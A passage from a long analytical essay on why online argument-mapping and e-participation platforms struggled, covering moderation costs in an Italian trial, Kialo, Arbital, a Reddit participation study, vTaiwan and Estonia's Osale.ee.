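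The forum's count of 290 ideas may also be too high. Map users could see what others had already proposed, and moderators removed duplicates, whereas in the forum ten people could propose the same electoral law in ten threads. If the team entered such repetitions as separate ideas when it rebuilt the forum, there were fewer distinct ideas and each one took more work. However, the hours for the map exclude the time participants spent learning the rules, splitting up their thoughts and finding the right place to post them. Even an extra quarter of an hour for each of the 152 people who completed the discussion would add 38 hours, nearly as much as the moderators spent.

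### Who pays, and when

In a map, moderators and authors organise every post before anyone else sees it, including posts that nobody will ever need. In a forum, whoever wants the results does this work afterwards, perhaps a paid analyst or perhaps each reader searching the thread alone, whom the website doesn't have to pay. A forum's organiser can also pick out the two most useful threads and ignore the rest.

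Moderating as people write can be worth the expense for a company or party with a definite question, because it knows in advance that it will want the results. Somebody running a public website has to pay for moderation from the first contributions, and may never find a client willing to pay for the finished map. This helps explain why the same method could seem almost free at Intel and still be hard to sustain in public.

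The Italian figures also give a rough estimate for a larger debate. The map took about 17 minutes of moderation for each person who completed the discussion, and the forum took a little over one minute. At those rates, a three-week debate with 10,000 people would need about 2,760 hours of moderation as a map, or 23 people working full-time throughout. A forum of the same size would need about 200 hours, which two people could manage. The estimate assumes that moderation hours rise in proportion to the number of participants, though they could plausibly rise faster or more slowly.

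### Two accounts of the same trial

The Italian team published its results more than once, and the tone changed. *Supporting Argumentation in Online Political Debate* (Iandoli, Quinto and colleagues, including Klein and Spada, 2018) reports that the forum produced more activity and more ideas than the map, and that forum users thought the collaboration was better. The map's advantages were that its users viewed and rated one another's posts more and made fewer "self-arguments", which are arguments participants add to support their own ideas.

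The 2023 account reports the same disappointing survey results but puts more weight on retention. Klein, Spada and Paulson write that map users "stuck with it" at almost the same rate as forum users, and infer that the map gave participants "an equally valuable experience". They add that map posts were about half as toxic as forum posts, according to an automatic scoring program. Klein and Majdoubi likewise report in *The medium is the message* that structured deliberation halved the number of highly toxic posts.

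Both accounts may be accurate about what they measured. The later one relies on retention and logins, and map users logged in 3.9 times on average, compared with 4.7 for forum users. Spada, Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Supporting large groups in e-deliberation through online argumentation platforms*, had already reported that the format made no significant difference to retention or activity. But a non-significant result in a trial of this size does not rule out a difference, and map users logged in 17 per cent less often. Participants also answered questions about their experience directly, and forum users answered more favourably, which counts against the claim that the experience was equally valuable. Only 95 people completed that survey, and they were probably the more committed ones, so it may miss the views of those who found the map too much trouble.

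The participants also had special reasons to persevere. They were party supporters discussing a subject that mattered to them, and according to Participedia, they knew they were taking part in research. Their patience over three weeks is weak evidence of how people who come across a public map by accident would behave.

It is unclear why map users proposed so few ideas. Klein, Spada and Paulson suggest that seeing the whole map made people think longer and compare their ideas with those already there. Moderators also removed duplicates, and some people may have decided that posting wasn't worth the effort. Each of these would lower the count, but the trial cannot show how much each contributed. The 2023 account recommends collecting ideas in a forum first and then moving the promising ones to a map. That seems sensible, but somebody would have to read the 290 ideas and choose which to move.

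### Why larger maps are harder to keep in order

Placing a point in a tidy map seems as if it should stay easy as the map grows. Suppose every branch divides into ten. In a map with 1,000 endpoints, a user who starts at the top makes three choices and reads about thirty headings. A map ten times as large adds only one more choice and about ten more headings.

Points are hard to place because they often fit reasonably in more than one part of the map. Someone on Mill Street writes that delivery vans must be able to reach the pharmacy. This could be an argument against closing the street, an argument for making it one-way, or a new issue about deliveries. If a user picks the expected branch nine times out of ten, they reach the expected place 73 per cent of the time after three choices and 66 per cent after four. With more levels, more points end up where other people won't look for them.

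Misplaced points then cause duplicates. The next person who is worried about the pharmacy looks under deliveries, finds nothing and writes the point again. To catch this, a moderator has to remember the earlier post or search the whole map for it. The number of possible duplicate pairs grows much faster than the number of posts. Going from 78 ideas to 290 multiplies the ideas by less than four, but it multiplies the pairs by about fourteen, from 3,003 to 41,905. In a good map, a moderator can usually compare a new post only with others in the same branch, but this works only if the earlier posts are in the right branches.

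Searching for matching words doesn't solve the problem either. "The shops would lose customers who drive" and "People will go to the retail park instead" share almost no words but may make the same point. Or the second may be a reason for the first, and a moderator who merges them would then remove a step in the argument. Moderators also have to reorganise a map as it grows. Five ideas for making the street safer fit under one issue, but fifty need subheadings, and whoever adds them has to move ideas that already have ratings and long chains of replies.

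Readers of Klein's contest entry raised several of these worries. One, who signed himself Sean, reasoned that finding the right place for a new post must take longer as content accumulates, so the method would become less practical just as it attracted the crowds it was meant for. He asked whether the program could suggest places. Klein replied that he had built such a feature a couple of years earlier but switched it off because its suggestions were not accurate or complete enough. He hoped to improve it by using the shape of the map and people's tendency to add posts near ones they have just read or written. Language models now make much better suggestions possible.

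Cristiano Ferri Faria, who worked on the Brazilian House of Representatives' online consultation site, liked the Deliberatorium but expected that having to find the right place in the map for a contribution would discourage some people. He thought others would only want to give a personal testimony, which has no obvious place in an argument map. He proposed letting people write however they liked and having moderators work harder to organise it. That would be easier for contributors, but it would return to moderators all the labour that unbundling had moved to authors.

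No trial has established how large a map can get before these problems overwhelm it. Klein, Spada and Paulson say the maximum is unknown, and that a map might grow too big for participants to find the topic that interests them. According to Participedia, the 640 people who enrolled in Italy were the largest group the team had worked with, and only half were assigned to the map.

### Whether upkeep falls as users learn

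Klein replies that much of this labour is teaching, and people need to learn the rules only once. At Naples, the share of correctly structured posts rose within three weeks. In the Italian discussion, most of the moderators' extra effort came in the first week, after which users found their way around much better. New people kept joining until the last day, so the fall in effort can't be explained entirely by users all having started at the same time.

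This is the best evidence against the labour explanation, but it has gaps. The published accounts do not break down the 42 hours or the number of posts by week, so part of the fall may have come from people posting less. A permanent public website also constantly receives beginners. If each one leaves after a week, its moderators never get past the stage that takes the most work, however quickly people learn.

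Learning also reduces only part of the work. Suppose a moderator needs one minute to read a post and six more to repair a faulty one. When a third of posts are faulty, as at the start in Naples, the average post takes three minutes. When 15 per cent are faulty, it takes 1.9 minutes. Just over a minute of extra searching for duplicates per post, as the map grows, would cancel that saving. Authors who have learned the method mislabel fewer posts, but they can still repeat a point they haven't seen in another branch.

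Klein also proposed handling the work by recruiting moderators from among the users. In his 2007 design, he suggested inviting authors with a good record to join the pool of editors, so that the supply of labour would grow along with the map, as it does on Wikipedia. Neither the Naples trial nor the Italian one tested this, because the organisers supplied the moderators in both.

Kialo, a site for pro and con debates, spreads the work among teams of moderators who also take part in its debates. They decide which claims to accept from writers, and they edit and rearrange debates as they grow. For *Managing conflict in online debate communities*, Beck, Neupane and Carroll (2019) spent ten months on the site as participants and observers. They found that conflict between moderators was typical. Some of it was useful, but some distracted moderators from looking after the debates and discouraged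 people from taking part.

Maps often took more labour to maintain because their moderators held opposing beliefs about the topic. Suppose two people moderate the Mill Street debate, and the one who wants to close the street merges "The shops would lose customers" with "Older people couldn't reach the pharmacy" under the heading of access. The merger is defensible, since both points are about people getting to the shops, but it reduces two arguments against closure to one. The other moderator, who opposes closure, separates them again. Neither has broken a rule, but they have spent time on upkeep without making the map tidier.

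The Italian organisers largely avoided this problem by using graduate students as moderators and telling them to stay neutral. Participants could complain about moderators' decisions, and no complaints were recorded, although Klein, Spada and Paulson admit they can't be sure that the students' own opinions had no effect. A volunteer site has less choice, because the people most willing to spend evenings tidying a debate about Mill Street are likely to care what happens to the street. Recruiting more of them adds hours but also potential opponents, since doubling a team from five to ten raises the number of pairs who might fall out from ten to 45.

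Beck and colleagues suggest showing moderators' positions on a topic in the program, so that other moderators can recognise and manage clashes of belief. This would scale well, since it needs no extra staff, but it could make things worse for a writer who sees that the person rejecting her claim holds the opposing view. Beck and colleagues identified a source of conflict but did not measure how many moderators left because of it, and Kialo kept growing after they published. Volunteers can evidently keep a very large collection of maps in working order, at least when most of the debates are small.

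## The view that people had too little reason to contribute or read

Kialo's moderators are volunteers, so some people clearly find it worthwhile to build maps. On this view such people are rare, because most contributors get very little from a map. They put in time and effort right away, while the benefit goes to people who read the map later, and on a new site those readers may never come.

Suppose the baker on Mill Street needs five minutes to find the node about lost customers and add that most of her customers come on foot. Her addition saves each later reader half a minute of searching through a forum. Ten readers would together save as much time as she spent, and a thousand would save more than eight hours, but she would get none of that time back. She may still want to defend her shop or win over her neighbours, but a forum suits those purposes at least as well, because her post appears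 under her name and people answer her.

### Who does the work and who gains

*Why CSCW Applications Fail* (Grudin, 1988) describes the same imbalance in software for office groups, or "computer-supported cooperative work" (CSCW). Grudin worked at MCC, the consortium where Conklin and Begeman built gIBIS. One of his examples is automatic meeting scheduling, in which a manager lists the people she wants to meet and the program searches their electronic calendars for a time when everyone is free. But usually only managers and their secretaries kept such calendars, so the program treated everyone else as free all day and booked meetings that clashed with their plans. For the feature to work, other staff would have had to maintain calendars they didn't otherwise need, mainly for the manager's convenience.

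Grudin thought companies kept paying for such features because the managers who approved them saw how they would help people like themselves and overlooked the work for others. Builders of mapping software may have made a similar mistake. Many were researchers who often wanted an overview of a complicated debate, so they could easily imagine reading a map.

His distinction fits the earlier trials fairly well. The NCR software team wrote its itIBIS notes for its own use and kept writing them for months. At Intel, contributors structured the discussion, which saved the IT staff time. That arrangement worked for one discussion of a subject people cared about, but it is a weak basis for a permanent website.

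Grudin later argued, in *Groupware and Social Dynamics* (1994), that group software can fail even if everyone would gain equally from it. Most of it becomes useful only when many people use it, and the first to try it may give up before then. Shared databases have a further problem because each person does best by reading what others have entered and adding nothing. If everyone does that, the database stays empty. Users of a public argument map have the same incentive.

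He also describes a management group that considered an issue-based information system but decided against using it. The manager wanted the group to appear united, and the program would have kept a permanent record of opposing positions. So even people who find the notation easy may have reasons not to put their arguments in a map.

Group software in general has done much better since. Duckert and Bjørn (2024), in *Revisiting Grudin's eight challenges for developers of groupware technologies 30 years later*, observed two companies and describe such software as essential infrastructure in organisations today. But an employer can tell staff to use a program and pay them for the time, while a public website has to reward its writers in some other way.

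### Kialo's search for an audience

Errikos Pitsos founded Kialo in 2011 and spent six years building it. The site had been open to the public for four months and already had 50 employees when Margolis (2018) profiled it for the Financial Times in *Meet the start-up that wants to sell you civilised debate*. Pitsos had put in an undisclosed amount of his own money and admitted he would have struggled to persuade a venture capitalist.

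Each claim in Kialo's pro and con trees has to be short and make a constructive point, so other users and moderators catch remarks like "I agree" or "Hahaha". People vote on how much a claim affects the one above it, and are not supposed to reward it for being funny or outrageous. In *Kialo*, a thread on the rationality forum LessWrong, the company explained that newcomers could only suggest claims until a debate's creators invited them to edit. This kept trolls out, but it made first-time contributors depend on a stranger's approval.

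The site could attract many contributors to a debate on a subject in the news, though most debates stayed far smaller. Margolis reports more than 3,000 contributors to a debate on Confederate monuments in the United States and 1,000 contributors to a Spanish-language debate on Catalan independence, but he doesn't say whether these figures include people who only voted. Both figures exceed the total enrolment of the Italian experiment.

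Pitsos hoped to earn money by licensing the software to companies and government organisations for internal discussions, and said some had already contacted him. Harvard's *Can Kialo turn online shouting into enlightened debate?*, a student's business case from late 2018, raised the concern that people might not seek out Kialo when they most needed reasoned debate. It suggested building Kialo's format into sites that people already used.

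Kialo found its audience in schools. Some high-school teachers and university professors were already using private areas of the site in early 2018. In 2019 the company launched Kialo Edu, a free version for teachers, and announced that all discussions there would be private. By March 2026, Kialo was reporting 200,000 classroom discussions, five million arguments and a team of more than 60. It has also advertised over a million users in the listing for its Google Classroom add-on. These are the company's own figures, and the number of users is hard to interpret because students can join a discussion through a link without opening an account.

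The public site remains open, and AllSides' *Kialo Media Bias*, a June 2026 listing, still describes it as a place for dialogue. But there are more than ten times as many classroom discussions as the roughly 18,000 public debates that Kialo reported in 2023.

Kialo's survival is weak evidence that a mapping site can cover its costs. Kialo says it has no premium features, carries no advertisements and sells no data, which rules out most ways a website earns money. In 2018 it depended on its founder for funding.

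### What teachers add

A teacher can supply the reasons to contribute and read that a public map lacks. She tells students to write, has classmates read their work, and may mark it. The students are also supposed to benefit from practising making and answering arguments, so in Grudin's terms, the people who do the work also gain from it. Canadian Teacher Magazine (2026) presents Kialo Edu as an alternative to formal spoken debates, with the advantage that students can write at different times.

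The school site uses the same pro and con tree as the public one, so its growth is evidence against the idea that people find the format too difficult. The company considers the site suitable for children aged eight and over. Common Sense's independent review, *Kialo Edu*, criticises the "dizzying" number of features and menus but recommends the site as better organised than a discussion board.

We learn much less from classroom use about whether anyone would choose to write in a map. Classroom use also doesn't produce the shared reference work that earlier builders wanted. A class that debates school uniforms starts with an empty page, even if a thousand other classes have covered the subject, and outsiders can't read the result. If all five million arguments came from the 200,000 classroom discussions, each would have about 25, or roughly one per pupil in an ordinary class. A map that small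 needs little upkeep, and nobody has to maintain it after the lesson.

### Arbital and the missing writers

Arbital needed people to choose to write for it. *Arbital postmortem* is a candid history by the site's co-founder, who signs as Alexei. In 2014 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, proposed a website for organising knowledge. Alexei looked into earlier attempts, found "a huge graveyard of projects", and said no, but he changed his mind in January 2015. Their plan was to start with explanations of difficult subjects, then add debate, notifications, ratings, and finally "karma", a measure of each user's standing.

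Yudkowsky designed the site and Alexei wrote the code. Alexei was willing to build for one user at first, as long as later users would be similar. But very few people write explanations as long and complex as Yudkowsky's, and Alexei had no idea who the first 10 to 100 users would be. He wanted to release a simple version within months and learn from the people who tried it. Yudkowsky argued that users couldn't give meaningful feedback until the product was good enough. The list of features grew, and a private version opened only at the end of 2015, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety. Many more months passed before anyone there besides Yudkowsky started using it.

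In 2016 the team, now with two more members, focused on intuitive explanations of mathematics. Everyone they asked liked the idea, but Alexei slowly realised that people wanted to read such explanations and almost nobody would write them. At its busiest, the site had about a dozen regular writers, who produced a few pages a week. Between 50 and 200 people a day read it, most of them redirected from Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The site needed more readers to attract writers, and more good pages to attract readers, so neither group grew, even after the team raised $300,000 that August.

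The team then moved on to debate. It built pages called "claims", each stating one proposition, on which users could enter a probability or say how far they agreed. Bloggers would link to the claims they discussed, so the same claim could appear in many posts. *Arbital as single conversational locus* (alexei and Eric B, December 2016) offered the site as a new home for the discussions LessWrong had lost as it declined. A few months later, Alexei concluded that nearly everyone in that community wanted better debate but almost nobody, himself included, would work for it. His two colleagues, who wanted to carry on, left. He started again with a blogging site for mathematicians, reasoning that people were already blogging, but burned out and stopped at the end of 2017.

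The team's mistakes make it hard to judge how much of this was due to lack of motive. Some would-be contributors complained that Arbital was still open only to people on an approved list, and nobody on the team liked recruiting users. Yudkowsky later objected that the project had run out of time before building the features meant to give people a reason to write. Ratings and karma were last in the plan, so the team never tested whether such rewards would have worked, though it did learn roughly how many people would write without them.

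Good writing alone didn't attract readers, either. LessWrong took over Arbital's public pages in February 2025, including about a quarter of a million words by Yudkowsky. The LessWrong team writes in *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* that most of this material had fewer readers than it deserved, perhaps because the platform never became popular.

### What writers wanted in return

In a comment on the *Arbital postmortem*, one person whom the Arbital team had invited to write about mathematics explained why he never did. He found it almost too easy to write for Math.StackExchange, where people post questions about mathematics and he got votes and thanks for his answers. He knew whom he was helping and what had confused them. On Arbital he would have had to pick a topic and write for nobody in particular, with little credit. He also disliked contributing one part of a longer explanation,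 because readers would understand his part only if other people had written theirs well.

Contributors to an argument map depend on one another in the same way. The baker's point about customers on foot makes sense as an answer to the node about lost trade, but it may stop making sense if a moderator rewords or moves that node.

A Kialo user who tried to explain why the site hadn't caught on complained that contributors can't use rhetoric to slant the discussion, that they get no credit for drawing attention to a point somebody else has already made or for putting it better, and that few people see even an excellent page. The user also found Kialo a poor place to learn about a subject, with too many objections in some places and obvious arguments missing in others, and thought the votes were little help in judging which arguments mattered.

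This is one person's opinion, but it exposes a conflict in the design of every argument map. Suppose ten shopkeepers are worried about losing trade. On a forum, each can write a post and may get a reply. On a map, once one of them has written the node, the other nine find their point already made. Readers then have one node to read instead of ten posts, but nine of the shopkeepers no longer have a reason to write.

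Debate.org gave its users more personal rewards, since each had a named opponent and other users voted on the debate. According to figures in *PAKT*, debates there averaged more than five rounds, so many people kept going once they had an opponent. Yet activity eventually fell too. Alexei suspects that people spent time on social media that they might have spent on sites like his. He thinks most people with 15 minutes to spare will choose Facebook over writing and linking claims.

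### Why Wikipedia found writers

Wikipedia succeeded even though its contributors also write for strangers without a byline and other people can rewrite their work. Those conditions alone therefore shouldn't be enough to put people off.

One difference is that Wikipedia's readers arrive with a question an article can answer, such as when a bridge opened or what a drug does. An argument-mapping page about closing Mill Street lists arguments and leaves the decision to the reader. Wikipedia's large readership also makes small edits worthwhile, since someone who notices a wrong date can correct it in a minute and every later visitor sees the correction.

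An early organiser of the Czech Wikipedia has argued that dedicated volunteers wrote most of the encyclopedia, with little help from random visitors who happened to click "edit". In his account, the community offered these volunteers ranks, social rewards and the chance to gain power. Another commenter on Arbital's history guessed that Wikipedia had also drawn on an existing community of wiki users at a time when there were fewer other places to write. That is plausible, and would make Wikipedia's early growth hard to repeat.

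A debate site can offer standing of this kind. Kialo gives trusted users the right to edit, and at one stage planned higher ranks with rights across all its public debates. Crediting people for small changes to a shared page is harder. LessWrong let users vote on individual revisions of its wiki pages, in the hope of rewarding good ones, but *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* reports that this "didn't quite work out". The site has since adopted Arbital's "lenses", separate versions of a page on one topic. An author who thinks she can do better writes a new lens, and readers' likes decide the order. Authors keep control of their own text, but on Mill Street lenses would produce several competing maps, and residents would have to read them all to be sure of seeing every argument.

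Finding readers is the bigger problem. Debatepedia copied Wikipedia closely but never had a comparable audience. Some people want arguments more than answers, such as students preparing for debates or officials writing briefings. Kialo's success in schools and Debategraph's with government clients suggest that these are the readers a debate page can rely on.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

Low participation is common in online political discussion, with or without a map. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) studied participation on Reddit. They recruited 520 people in the United States through advertisements and randomly assigned them to six private communities. Over four weeks in summer 2024, they posted 20 political issues for discussion and surveyed the members weekly.

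The discussions drew 5,819 comments from 331 people, one of whom wrote 114. The other 189 members, more than a third of the total, wrote nothing. The researchers compared silent members with active ones, leaving out silent members who had also stopped answering the surveys. Demographic traits such as age and gender did not significantly predict who stayed silent, but impressions of the group did. Silent members were more likely to find the discussions toxic and polarised, and less likely to find them respectful, constructive or enjoyable.

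Among people who wrote at least once, the pattern was nearly the reverse. Those who thought the group toxic, polarised and ignorant wrote more. So did men, people with a strong interest in politics, and people whose views were further from what they took to be the group's. Members formed these impressions even though the discussions were fairly polite: an automatic scoring program rated the comments at only 0.11 for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. The surveys ran alongside the discussions, so writing a lot may have made people notice more hostility, and noticing hostility may also have made them write more.

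In two of the communities, the researchers paid members $2 for each day on which they wrote a serious comment, up to $40. This spread the comments more evenly among members, as measured by the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Oswald and colleagues call the effect limited for such a strong incentive. The payments would also be expensive to keep up, since paying 10,000 people to write on one day a week would cost about $1 million a year.

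Two other communities received reminders to stay civil and on topic, which made no measurable difference. There was little toxicity to reduce, and the researchers did not enforce the rules by removing comments. People whose earlier comments had received more upvotes than downvotes tended to write more the next day. This exploratory finding is consistent with what the invited mathematician said about votes and thanks, but popular commenters may just have been keener to write. The Max Planck Society's summary of the study, *Online discussions*, suggests giving non-monetary rewards for first contributions and good ones, enforcing rules consistently, and capping the number of comments.

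Like the D-BAS trial, the experiment suggests that many visitors to mapping platforms would have stayed silent even if the notation had been perfect. Some participants said they had nothing to add or felt intimidated by how sophisticated the discussion was. A map that already sets out the main arguments could make people feel more intimidated.

A well-moderated map might encourage people who stay quiet because of hostility, since posts in the Italian map were less toxic than those in the forum. But if heavy contributors come to fight, the same map could lose the people who write the most. We can't tell from the Reddit study which effect would be larger. It had only two communities for each treatment, and most of its members were politically liberal, so they had less to fight about than the general public.

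### Groups that wanted better debate

Rationalists and effective altruists (who try to work out how to do the most good) pose a problem for this explanation. Both groups argue at length on their own forums and say they want to reason better, so if lack of motive were the main obstacle, argument maps should have caught on there. They didn't, and one advocate of Kialo-style tools found both communities lukewarm about the idea.

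Members have offered several reasons. Some think that few people know about argument mapping or have seen a good case for it. Others say they already do something similar in conversation, called double crux, in which two people who disagree look for a belief that would change both their minds if it turned out to be false. Another explanation is that many disagreements, particularly about AI safety, depend on judgements that people find hard to put into words, and mapping doesn't make those judgements clearer. That would be a reason to doubt maps even if people were motivated to use them.

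Alexei thought these communities wanted good debate but didn't want to work for it. He concedes that LessWrong's recovery after he gave up on Arbital is some evidence against this view. LessWrong's members write long, careful posts for no pay, so they evidently will work hard on an argument when it appears under their own name, in the order they choose, and brings them replies.

The objection therefore defeats the simplest version of the view, that people are unwilling to make an effort. People who are willing may still get more in return from a post than from a map. If so, motive and notation are partly the same problem, because splitting an argument into shared nodes also removes much of what its author would get credit for. When LessWrong imported Arbital's pages, it also brought back claims, which a reader can use just by entering a probability.

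## The view that the maps were never tied to decisions

People also join debates because they want to change what happens. Mill Street's residents might put up with an awkward notation if the council had promised to use their map to decide the street's future. Many people who study or organise public participation think better software would have changed little because mapping platforms lacked a mandate, which is a commitment, made before a discussion starts, about what a decision-maker will do with the result.

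*CrowdLaw for Congress* (2021), a guide from the Governance Lab at New York University, advises legislatures to commit publicly to acting on public input, even if they promise only to consider it and reply. In Mexico City, the mayor guaranteed that any proposal with enough signatures would go into the draft of a new city constitution. According to the guide, this guarantee raised participation. The mayor's office in Reykjavik commits to taking up the top ideas from the city's website every month. Over half the population is on the site, and the city has carried out more than 600 projects. In Madrid, according to the guide, residents' proposals were poor because a rule stopped the government from giving feedback on them.

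These examples come from advocates, and none of them compares a city before and after it made a promise. vTaiwan, a national consultation process in Taiwan, is a better test because its history is longer and people have recorded its failures as well as its successes.

### How an issue entered vTaiwan

In spring 2014, protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament for over three weeks because the government had negotiated a trade agreement with China behind closed doors. That December a minister, Jaclyn Tsai, attended an event held by g0v, a community of volunteer programmers who had supported the protest. She asked them to build a platform where the whole country could discuss policy, and promised that the government would take part and respond.

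vTaiwan, which they launched in 2015, wasn't an argument map. Its best-known component is Polis, a program in which people write short statements and vote on one another's but cannot reply. But vTaiwan had something that most mapping platforms lacked, because a government agency agreed to take part before each discussion began. *CrowdLaw for Congress* describes four stages:

1. Proposal: Anyone could suggest an issue at a weekly meeting. It went ahead only if the responsible agency accepted it and a facilitator took charge of it.
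2. Opinion: For at least a month, people filled in questionnaires, voted in Polis and asked questions on a forum. An agency that a user tagged there had to answer within seven days.
3. Reflection: Officials, experts, companies and active participants met in person, while others watched online and sent in comments.
4. Ratification: The agency turned the rough consensus into a draft bill, or settled the matter with a guideline or statement. A statement often explained point by point why there would be no new law.

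### Ride-hailing and alcohol

The most famous case was a 2015 consultation on Uber, which had arrived in Taiwan in 2013 and angered taxi drivers. *CrowdLaw for Congress* reports that 925 people voted in Polis, but Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, puts the number above 4,500. According to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018), voters split into two camps, with about twice as many against Uber as for it. As each side looked for statements that would win over the other, the two camps arrived at seven statements that nearly everyone approved, including one that private passenger vehicles should be registered. Uber and the taxi groups accepted the outcome, and the transport ministry pledged to write it into the rules.

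Summaries of the case often leave out what happened next. In December 2016, parliament raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger transport from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million, or about $780,000 (Fortune, 2016). Uber suspended its service two months later and, in *We Look Forward To Serving You Again* (2017), blamed the regulations. A ministry official told reporters that Taiwan had never wanted to chase Uber out, but that the company had to be "a legitimate business" (Fortune, 2017). Uber has since returned, and its newer services include a motorcycle taxi trial (TaiwanPlus, *Uber Launches Motorcycle Taxi Trial in Taipei's Beitou*).

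The fines didn't necessarily break the agreement, since participants had asked for fair regulation. But Uber still said it was a technology company, while the authorities said it was a transport company. Uber's legal position depended on that question, and broad approval of seven principles had not settled it.

The alcohol case shows more clearly the limits of a promise from one part of government. The finance ministry had spent about four years trying to legalise online sales, while merchants and groups worried about children argued without addressing each other's points. In March 2016, about 450 people discussed the question on vTaiwan. Within weeks they had agreed that only a few companies should sell alcohol online, and that buyers should pay by credit card and collect their purchases from convenience stores, where staff could check their age. By late April the government had put these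 suggestions into a draft bill and sent it to parliament. Then a new president, Tsai Ing-wen, took office, and her administration withdrew all bills awaiting approval. The alcohol bill never became law, although the ministry had done everything vTaiwan's procedure required.

### What was binding and what was custom

Officials had to answer forum comments within seven days, and since 2017 every ministry has had to appoint at least one participation officer to work with the public. Everything else depended on custom, so an agency could decline an issue, and nobody had to accept the result of a discussion. Jason Hsu, an opposition legislator who had helped create vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth". Supporters tried to give vTaiwan a legal basis through a clause in a digital communications bill, but the bill did not pass parliament in 2019.

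Because the government had no legal duty to act on vTaiwan's results, the main evidence of the process's influence is a success rate that later accounts have overstated. In early 2018, g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* (2018) said the process had covered 26 cases and that 80 per cent, or about 21, had led to "some decisive government action". *CrowdLaw for Congress* describes the 26 cases as 26 pieces of legislation. Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, which Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, co-wrote, says that 80 per cent of 28 issues led to legislative action. The Tyee (2020) counts only around a dozen laws and regulations in force.

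"Government action" is vague enough to include a bill that died. PDIS's *A Strong Democracy Is a Digital Democracy*, from the government office that Tang set up, lists the alcohol consultation among vTaiwan's successes. Even a dozen laws and regulations would be far more than can be credited to any argument-mapping platform. But agencies had agreed to discuss all of these issues, so the success rate covers subjects on which officials already wanted help. It doesn't measure how often vTaiwan would have persuaded an unwilling government.

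The usual participation figure, 200,000 people, may also be misleading. Participedia's *vTaiwan* (2021) gives it as the size of the mailing list and says individual Polis discussions had drawn between 350 and 2,300 people. Even if each of the 28 issues had attracted 2,300 different people, the total would be below 65,000.

### Why use fell

Hsu later said that the government hadn't used vTaiwan for any major decision since 2018, and that legislators didn't take it seriously because they had no duty to adopt its recommendations. Beth Noveck directs the Governance Lab, which had celebrated the project. In *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, she quotes Hsu and says she had feared this would happen.

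Tang and her co-authors also mention the lack of a mandate, the effort the process demanded of volunteers, its narrow focus, and the pandemic, which interrupted face-to-face meetings. The pandemic could have worsened the trouble but not started it, because it began about two years after the date Hsu gives. The narrow focus was partly the government's choice. Tsai's administration used vTaiwan only for the digital economy, and one of g0v's founders thought the government should have tried it on pension and labour reform, which mattered to more people. European Democracy Hub doubts this would have worked, since those conflicts follow party and ideological lines.

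The lack of a binding mandate can't by itself explain why use of vTaiwan fell, because vTaiwan had no such mandate in its best years either. Politicians' interest did change. Custom was enough while ministers wanted the process to succeed. A legal duty might have carried it through a change of government, but the bill failed, so this was never tested.

Some indirect evidence comes from Join, a Taiwanese government website for petitions and consultations that opened in 2015. If a proposal gets 5,000 supporters, the responsible agencies must give a reasoned response, though they may reject the proposal. In one case, a group of businesswomen proposed allowing wider sales of menstrual cups and gathered 6,100 supporters in two weeks. The authorities approved the proposal in March 2017. By 2018, nearly five million of Taiwan's 23 million people were on Join, and Plurality reports that roughly half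 the population has used it.

The duty to reply may have helped, but Join also covers every subject, has civil servants to run it, and lets people take part just by supporting a petition, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the duty. It does show how a threshold can keep such a duty manageable for a government. Of 13,853 proposals made by June 2022, only 289 (about 2 per cent) reached the threshold, which works out to some 40 formal replies a year from the whole government.

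### A duty to reply in Estonia

Estonia's government opened its participation portal, Osale.ee, in 2007. Ministries could publish draft laws for comment, and citizens could propose ideas and vote on them. *Understanding the Failure of E-Participation Projects* (Toots, 2015) reconstructed the portal's history from documents and interviews, and the journal article *Why E-participation systems fail* (2019) examined the same case.

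Formally, users had a strong right to an answer. If other users voted for or commented on an idea, the portal's coordinator forwarded it to the relevant ministry, which had 30 days to give a reasoned reply. After a consultation, the ministry had 30 days to explain which opinions it had taken into account. Yet average weekly visits fell from 1,372 in 2009 to 316 in 2014. The portal held 17 consultations in 2014, of which 13 received no comments and the most popular received two. An evaluation the next year found that five to ten active citizens were the main people still benefiting from the site.

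Many ministries treated the portal as a formality. Publishing drafts there was voluntary, according to Participedia, and some important ones never appeared. Others were posted too late for comments to change much. Most citizens' ideas got a formal answer at best, and some comments got none. Influential interest groups preferred to email officials directly. In 2011 the coordinator who had promoted the portal left, and the government introduced a separate system that officials had to use for draft laws. No leading politician championed Osale.ee. The people Toots interviewed also complained about the portal's design but thought its weak link to policy-making mattered more.

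It seems safe to conclude from Osale.ee that a duty to reply does little when the reply can be a formality and nobody enforces it. A supporter of mandates could fairly object that Osale.ee never had a real one, since ministries ignored their obligations. But if every mandate that fails is then judged not to have been real, no evidence could count against the supporter's view.

Another Estonian site, Petitsioon.ee, attracted more users than Osale.ee even though there were no detailed rules for sending petitions to parliament until 2014. A home owners' association opened the petition site in 2010. By 2014, 7 per cent of internet users had used it, compared with 1 per cent who had visited Osale.ee. After a party-financing scandal in 2012, a manifesto for political reform collected more than 17,000 signatures on Petitsioon.ee in a week.

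The scandal also led politicians, academics and civic groups to set up the People's Assembly, a website that was open for three weeks in January 2013. It drew 60,000 visitors, nearly 2,000 registered users and about 6,000 proposals and comments. Experts and a public deliberation day reduced these to 15 proposals for parliament. One result was a right to send parliament any proposal with at least 1,000 signatures. People took part first and gained a formal channel afterwards, the reverse of what the mandate view would predict.

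### Turnout and influence

Advocates of mandates often merge the claim that a mandate raises participation with the claim that it makes the result matter. The evidence that mandates raise participation is mixed. Madrid's participation site attracted almost half a million sign-ups although, by Noveck's account, only one of residents' 28,000 proposals became policy. Sign-ups later fell dramatically, so people may join because they hope to influence policy, then lose interest when they are disappointed. All Our Ideas, free software that asks people to choose between two statements, had collected 29.7 million responses by the time of the Governance Lab's guide, with no general promise that anyone would act on them. Kialo and Wikipedia also grew without mandates. When the computer science department in Düsseldorf promised to consider the results of its D-BAS discussion, only 47 people logged in.

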